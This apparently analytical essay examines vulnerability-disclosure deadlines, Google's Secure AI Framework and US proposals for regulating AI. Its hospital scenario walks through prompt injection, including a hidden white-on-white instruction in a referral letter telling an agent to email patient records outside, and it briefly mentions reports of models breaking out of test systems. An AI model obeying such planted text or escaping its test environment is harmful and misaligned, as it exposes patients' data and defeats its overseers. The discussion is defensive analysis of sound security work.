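Until November 2026, Project Zero gave a software maker 90 days to produce a patch and, if the patch came in time, waited until 30 days after its release to publish the details. In an example from Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a patch on day 83 meant publication on day 113. Under the new policy, Project Zero always publishes on day 90, which would leave customers a week to install the same patch. The period drops to 60 days in 2027 and 30 days in 2028.

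Silvanovich gave two main reasons. AI has made attackers more likely to find the same flaw while the maker is still working on it. Attackers can also work out a flaw from its patch almost at once, so withholding the details for another 30 days gives users a false sense of secrecy. Silvanovich admitted that this picture of attackers is imperfect. Attackers who can't yet work out a flaw from its patch will get the published details sooner, while many customers are still exposed by the slow updates that Snyder complained about in 2023.

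Some makers told Project Zero that a very strict deadline would push its reports ahead of more serious ones from other people. The backlog example, in which volunteers receive 40 reports a month and can fix 10, supports their concern. If Project Zero sends 5 of the 40, the volunteers can meet a 30-day deadline by fixing those first, but they can then fix only 5 of the other 35 flaws. If it sends 20, they will in the long run miss the deadline for at least half of its reports, even if the deadline is 90 days. A deadline can persuade a rich company to hire more engineers, but it doesn't give volunteers more time to fix flaws.

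Vendors also warned that companies with no hope of meeting the deadline might stop trying. Project Zero chose to shorten the deadline in stages partly for this reason.

Disclosure deadlines have worked well with software makers who can meet them. Project Zero (2019) counted 1,927 flaws reported since February 2015. Makers fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 within a 14-day grace period, and the remaining 60 became public without a patch. The new policy has no grace period, and about 15% of the 1,927 flaws would have missed its 90-day limit, though some makers would no doubt have worked faster without the extra two weeks. It is hard to tell from these figures how many makers could meet a 30-day deadline.

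A rushed fix can be incomplete, and Google blamed incomplete fixes for the variants of 2022. A rushed patch can also break a customer's systems, and that customer will then test the next patch for longer or skip it. The figures on patch failures that Google asked for in 2023 would help determine how short a deadline can safely be.

Silvanovich encouraged software makers to prepare measures other than patches. Some are already experimenting with temporarily switching off the faulty part of a program, which can protect users while engineers work on a proper repair. With such measures, 60 days looks reasonable for large companies. Thirty days will be too short for many volunteer projects unless tools like CodeMender help them fix far more flaws, and the policy sets no separate deadline for these projects.

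## Securing AI systems and regulating their use

An AI tool that defends a company can also give attackers a way in. In a February 2024 essay in his newsletter with Venables, Snyder wrote that attackers take "the path of least resistance", so they would seldom attack the model itself. Policymakers had mostly worried about models, and Snyder wanted more attention paid to what he called "mundane" risks in the hardware, operating systems and interfaces around the models.

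In its white paper of the same month, Google added that people use a model only through a product that contains it, and that some of the product's other software is often old.

### Three ways into a hospital chatbot

Suppose a hospital has a chatbot that answers patients' questions and looks up their appointments. An attacker wants the hospital's records.

The attacker could get in without involving the model. One way is to trick a nurse into typing a password on a fake login page, then read whatever the nurse is allowed to read. This takes no knowledge of AI. Another is to use an exposed interface. The chatbot finds appointments by sending requests to the records system, and if the developers forgot to make that system check who is asking, anyone who finds its address can send the same requests.

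The attacker could also try prompt injection by telling the chatbot to ignore its rules and list every patient seen that day. This fails if the chatbot can look up only the person who has logged in. It may well work if the developers gave the chatbot access to every record and relied on the model to refuse.

Snyder seems to be right about this chatbot, since even the hostile text does serious harm only if someone has been careless with permissions. Ari Schwartz, who runs the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, gave some support for Snyder's view at the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy's panel in June 2026. He said people in the field still told him that compromised identities were their biggest problem, though he thought this might change within months.

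### When the chatbot can act

Suppose the hospital replaces the chatbot with an agent that reads referral letters, updates records and sends emails. The attacker sends a letter containing an instruction, in white type on a white page, to email the last hundred patients' records to an outside address. Nobody has to click on anything or give away a password, because the agent needs to read letters and have access to the records and the email account to do its job.

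This is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker never prompts the model directly. In an example from Google's *Focus on Agents*, a rule hidden in a calendar invitation makes an agent open the user's front door when the user later says an unrelated word. *AI risk and resilience* (2026), from Google's security consulting business Mandiant, describes attackers moving from typed prompts to indirect injection and to tampering with the components that companies use to build AI systems. Mandiant warned that a single poisoned data source could turn a trusted agent into a tool for exploring a company's network.

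Agents weaken Snyder's claim, because when an agent reads letters from strangers, sending it a letter may be easier than stealing a password. But the damage still depends on ordinary permissions. One letter could expose all 300,000 of the hospital's records if the agent can open them all, but only one record if the agent can open only that of the patient named in the letter. So Snyder's advice to pay attention to the system around the model still makes sense, even where his prediction about attackers fails.

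### Six elements and a hospital

Google published the Secure AI Framework (SAIF) in 2023 as an outward version of the framework it used internally. Google calls it "conceptual", and its six elements are broad. At the hospital, they might lead to controls like these:

- Expand strong security foundations to AI: the hospital checks and limits what people can type into the chatbot, as it already does with web forms.
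- Extend detection and response to AI: staff monitor what goes into and comes out of the model, and investigate an answer that contains fifty patients' names.
- Automate defences: software suspends the agent's account when it starts opening records much faster than usual.
- Harmonise controls across platforms: the chatbot, the agent and the tool that transcribes doctors' notes all use the same system of logins and permissions.
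- Adapt controls and speed up feedback: testers regularly attack the agent, and engineers use the successful attacks to improve its defences.
- Consider AI risks in the context of the business: before launch, the hospital works out what would happen if the agent updated the wrong patient's record.

For the first element, Google compared prompt injection to SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types a database command into a web form. The comparison somewhat understates the problem. Programmers can largely prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. A language model, however, processes instructions and data together. Developers can mark which parts are instructions, but the model may still follow instructions in a cleverly written letter. Google Cloud now advises customers to treat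 prompts as code, which is a more accurate comparison.

The additions for agents rely less on the model's judgement. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced SAIF 2.0 with three principles: agents need clearly defined human controllers, limited powers, and actions and plans that people can observe. To apply these, Google requires a user to approve any action that changes the user's data or that the agent takes on the user's behalf. The agent gets only the permissions it needs for the task, and the system logs what it does.

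The approval rule could be hard to follow in a busy hospital. If the agent handles 400 letters a day and takes three actions on each, someone has to approve 1,200 actions. At ten seconds each, that takes more than three hours, and a bored clerk will soon approve them without reading. A more sensible rule would require approval only for risky actions, such as sending records outside the hospital, and rely on narrow permissions for the rest.

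Google's *SAIF Map* fits Snyder's argument because it covers data, infrastructure, the model and the application, unlike approaches that focus mainly on the model. But most of the 15 risks in Google's *SAIF Risk Map* are specific to AI, such as data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. The list does not include stolen staff passwords. The first of SAIF's six elements should cover them, but a hospital that worked only from the list of risks could overlook one of the most likely attacks.

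### The Coalition for Secure AI

Snyder's only known remark about SAIF is in the 2024 essay, where he called it "a vehicle to collaborate on best practices for securing AI systems". Google used almost the same words in the white paper, so this was probably the company's standard description.

Google later helped found the Coalition for Secure AI, which OASIS Open, a standards consortium, hosts. Google's *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI among the other founding members. One of the coalition's first projects was on the software supply chain. Google wanted to take a method of recording how software was made and extend it to AI models. These records would help a hospital, for example, check whether someone had tampered with a model before it arrived.

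In September 2025, Google donated data from its Secure AI Framework (SAIF) to the Coalition for Secure AI, including the material for a risk map. The coalition promised to keep the map updated (Coalition for Secure AI, 2025). Google's competitors can now help correct the list of risks.

Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment* is a voluntary questionnaire for companies with AI agents. It is for information only, and Google doesn't collect the answers. A hospital may answer more honestly because its answers stay private, but its patients and regulators will not learn from the questionnaire whether the agent is safe.

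Readers can also expect only so much from a framework written by companies that sell AI. Google has good reason to want its customers to use agents securely, but less reason to tell a hospital that it would be better off without one. The white paper's examples of good controls include Google's own products.

Google wanted governments to write secure AI principles into their purchasing guidelines and their rules for critical infrastructure. A hospital and the companies selling to it would then have to take the principles more seriously.

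### Snyder's recommendations to governments

In the essay, Snyder made three sets of recommendations, which Google's white paper explained in more detail. In the first, he called for AI to be secure from the start, with guardrails on autonomous defences, which respond to attacks without waiting for a person. Google wanted people to be able to audit, redirect and stop these systems, with the amount of human oversight depending on the risk.

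At the hospital, software could safely block a suspicious login to the car park system at three in the morning. But someone who knows the ward should decide whether to disconnect the network that carries the intensive care monitors. If malicious software is spreading through that network, waiting ten minutes for a decision could also be dangerous. Matching oversight to risk is sensible, but it doesn't settle whether the software should act alone in a case like this.

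Snyder's second recommendation was to regulate AI in a way that lets defenders adopt it, especially in critical infrastructure and the public sector. He feared a future in which "attackers can innovate but defenders cannot". Google opposed policies that would restrict AI in high-risk systems or let people opt out of AI security checks. It argued that one user who opts out can endanger everyone else on the network.

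Google is right about the shared danger. But some of these checks score how likely a customer is to be a fraudster, and a wrong score could lock an innocent person out of a bank account. Lawmakers could prevent people from opting out of the check and still give them the right to have a human review the result.

The third recommendation was to promote research on defence. Snyder thought published work tended to concentrate on attacks on AI or attacks using it, and he wanted more on how to build defences. Google had just announced millions of dollars in research grants for universities. More money for defence seems justified, though researchers still need to invent attacks, if only to test the defences.

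### The argument about training data

Snyder's example of a harmful regulation was a ban on training models with publicly available data, which attackers would ignore while law-abiding companies complied. Google added that the most powerful models are first trained on large public datasets, so defenders would lose a valuable source of data.

The example shows that such a ban would be a poor way to disarm criminals. The example has also become more persuasive since 2024, because general language models have proved good at finding flaws in code. These models need far more than security data, so exempting security data alone would not protect defenders from a ban.

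But people who want limits on training data are usually trying to protect privacy or copyright. The fact that criminals would ignore a law is a weak argument against it. A ban on buying stolen medical records is a good law even though it, too, restricts only honest researchers.

Publicly available data can still cause harm when a model is trained on it. Models sometimes memorise names and addresses from their training data and reveal them later, as Google acknowledges in its guidance on agents. If a thief posts a hospital's records online, they are literally publicly available, but the patients have good reason to object to a company training a model on those records.

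On copyright, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) defends training on public web data as fair use and compares it to an art student taking inspiration from a gallery. Google has a lot of money at stake in that interpretation. It also thinks developers should let website owners keep their content out of training with a simple tag, which is an option between a complete ban and no limits. A law requiring developers to respect such tags would probably do little harm to defenders, since people who publish information about software flaws generally want defenders to use it.

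Snyder's example also leaves out the misuse of released models. Most attackers don't need to train a model, because they can use one that a legitimate company has trained. The hackers in Google's threat reports used Gemini and Alibaba's Qwen. If a ban made these models worse, it would hurt attackers as well as defenders, at least until developers in other countries caught up.

Access to finished models therefore matters more for security than Snyder's example suggests. Google recommended sanctions and limits on access to computing power in its white paper to keep hostile states from getting the most advanced AI, but these measures would do little about a model that anyone can already download.

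### Charlet on the June 2026 executive order

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a clearinghouse for software flaws, which AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could join voluntarily. The clearinghouse would coordinate the search for flaws, confirm them and help distribute patches. Ten days later, Kate Charlet of Google welcomed the order at the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy's panel.

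Charlet's advice to Congress was similar to Snyder's second recommendation. She said defenders could make real progress without the latest models, and she wanted the government to help them through procurement, modernisation and cloud services. She added that basics such as password management and two-factor authentication remain "as relevant as ever". She expected a difficult 12 to 18 months before AI gave defenders the advantage.

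Schwartz explained why a clearinghouse might help. An infrastructure company that usually received two or three patches at a time from a security vendor had received 50. It had to test each one against its other systems, and the vendor warned that other software makers would soon send just as many. Companies in this position could tell each other which patches were urgent and which had broken something.

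Schwartz most wanted Congress to pass a long-term renewal of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. The act gives legal protection to companies that share information about threats, but Congress had been extending it for only months at a time. This may have been the most useful suggestion of the afternoon, because the data advantage Snyder described depends on such sharing.

The panel also discussed who should get powerful models first. A House bill published that week would give some maintainers of open-source software early access, and the executive order provides it for federal agencies. Liz Chernow of Comcast wanted operators of critical infrastructure to have it too, and objected to letting a single AI company choose them. She was talking about Anthropic's Glasswing programme, which gave selected companies early use of its Mythos model to look for flaws. The same objection applies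 to Google, whose *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* describes giving governments and selected businesses early access to the company's cyber tools.

*Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, also supports a government clearinghouse. CSIS wants every organisation that uses business software to strengthen its defences, ideally within a few months. This would be difficult for a company that can test only three patches at a time.

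### Walker's industry regulator

In its June 2026 governance paper, Google proposed a new regulator for the most advanced AI models, called a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. The industry would fund it and a federal agency would oversee it. Google based the proposal mainly on FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission.

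Any company that has developed a frontier model would have to belong. At first, "frontier model" could mean one whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, until experts agree on a test of what models can do. Each company would publish a safety framework, and before releasing a significantly new model it would formally state that it had followed the framework. Outside auditors would check once a year whether it had, give the company a chance to respond to their findings, and then send their report to the regulator in confidence.

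Google does not make clear how much of this would be compulsory. It points out that bodies like FINRA enforce binding rules, and says AI companies "could be required" to submit their models to deeper audits later. But Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, called the audits "voluntary". Google also does not say whether the regulator could stop a release. A company's statement that it has followed its own framework is a much weaker check than a review by someone who can refuse permission.

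Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, defended the idea on the *Scaling Laws* podcast in July, arguing that a private body could hire experts at market salaries and change its standards as quickly as the models change (Frazier and Walker, 2026). He did not want it to replace testing by government agencies. The host, Kevin Frazier, asked why Congress shouldn't require a kill switch, given recent reports of models breaking out of their test systems. Walker replied that the aim should be to build models safe enough that nobody needs one.

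The proposal has had some influence. On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published his own plan for a body modelled on FINRA, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal.

Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) calls for something stricter. It responds to a similar offer that AI companies made to G7 leaders, and recommends accepting it on condition that the standards are enforceable and that governments and civil society help write them.

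The case for binding review before release is strongest for downloadable models, since no regulator can recall them afterwards. The main objection, which Snyder's second recommendation suggests, is that review also delays defenders who could use the model to find and fix flaws. Meanwhile, attackers might be using a foreign model that no American agency has reviewed.

Early access would answer much of this objection. If software makers and hospitals could use a model while the government reviewed it, the delay would mainly affect everyone else, including most attackers. For models that are very good at finding flaws, binding review with early access looks better than Google's proposal. It would be harder to justify for ordinary models, and a reviewer without enough expert staff could make the delay much longer.

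Neither the FARO nor a review of frontier models would do much about the risks that Snyder called mundane. Google wants the new regulator to deal only with the most advanced models and would leave everyday AI products to existing laws, with some updates. Those laws would cover a hospital agent built on a cheaper model. American health privacy law already requires the hospital to protect its records, but a shop using the same agent to read customers' letters faces much looser rules, and SAIF would still be optional for it.
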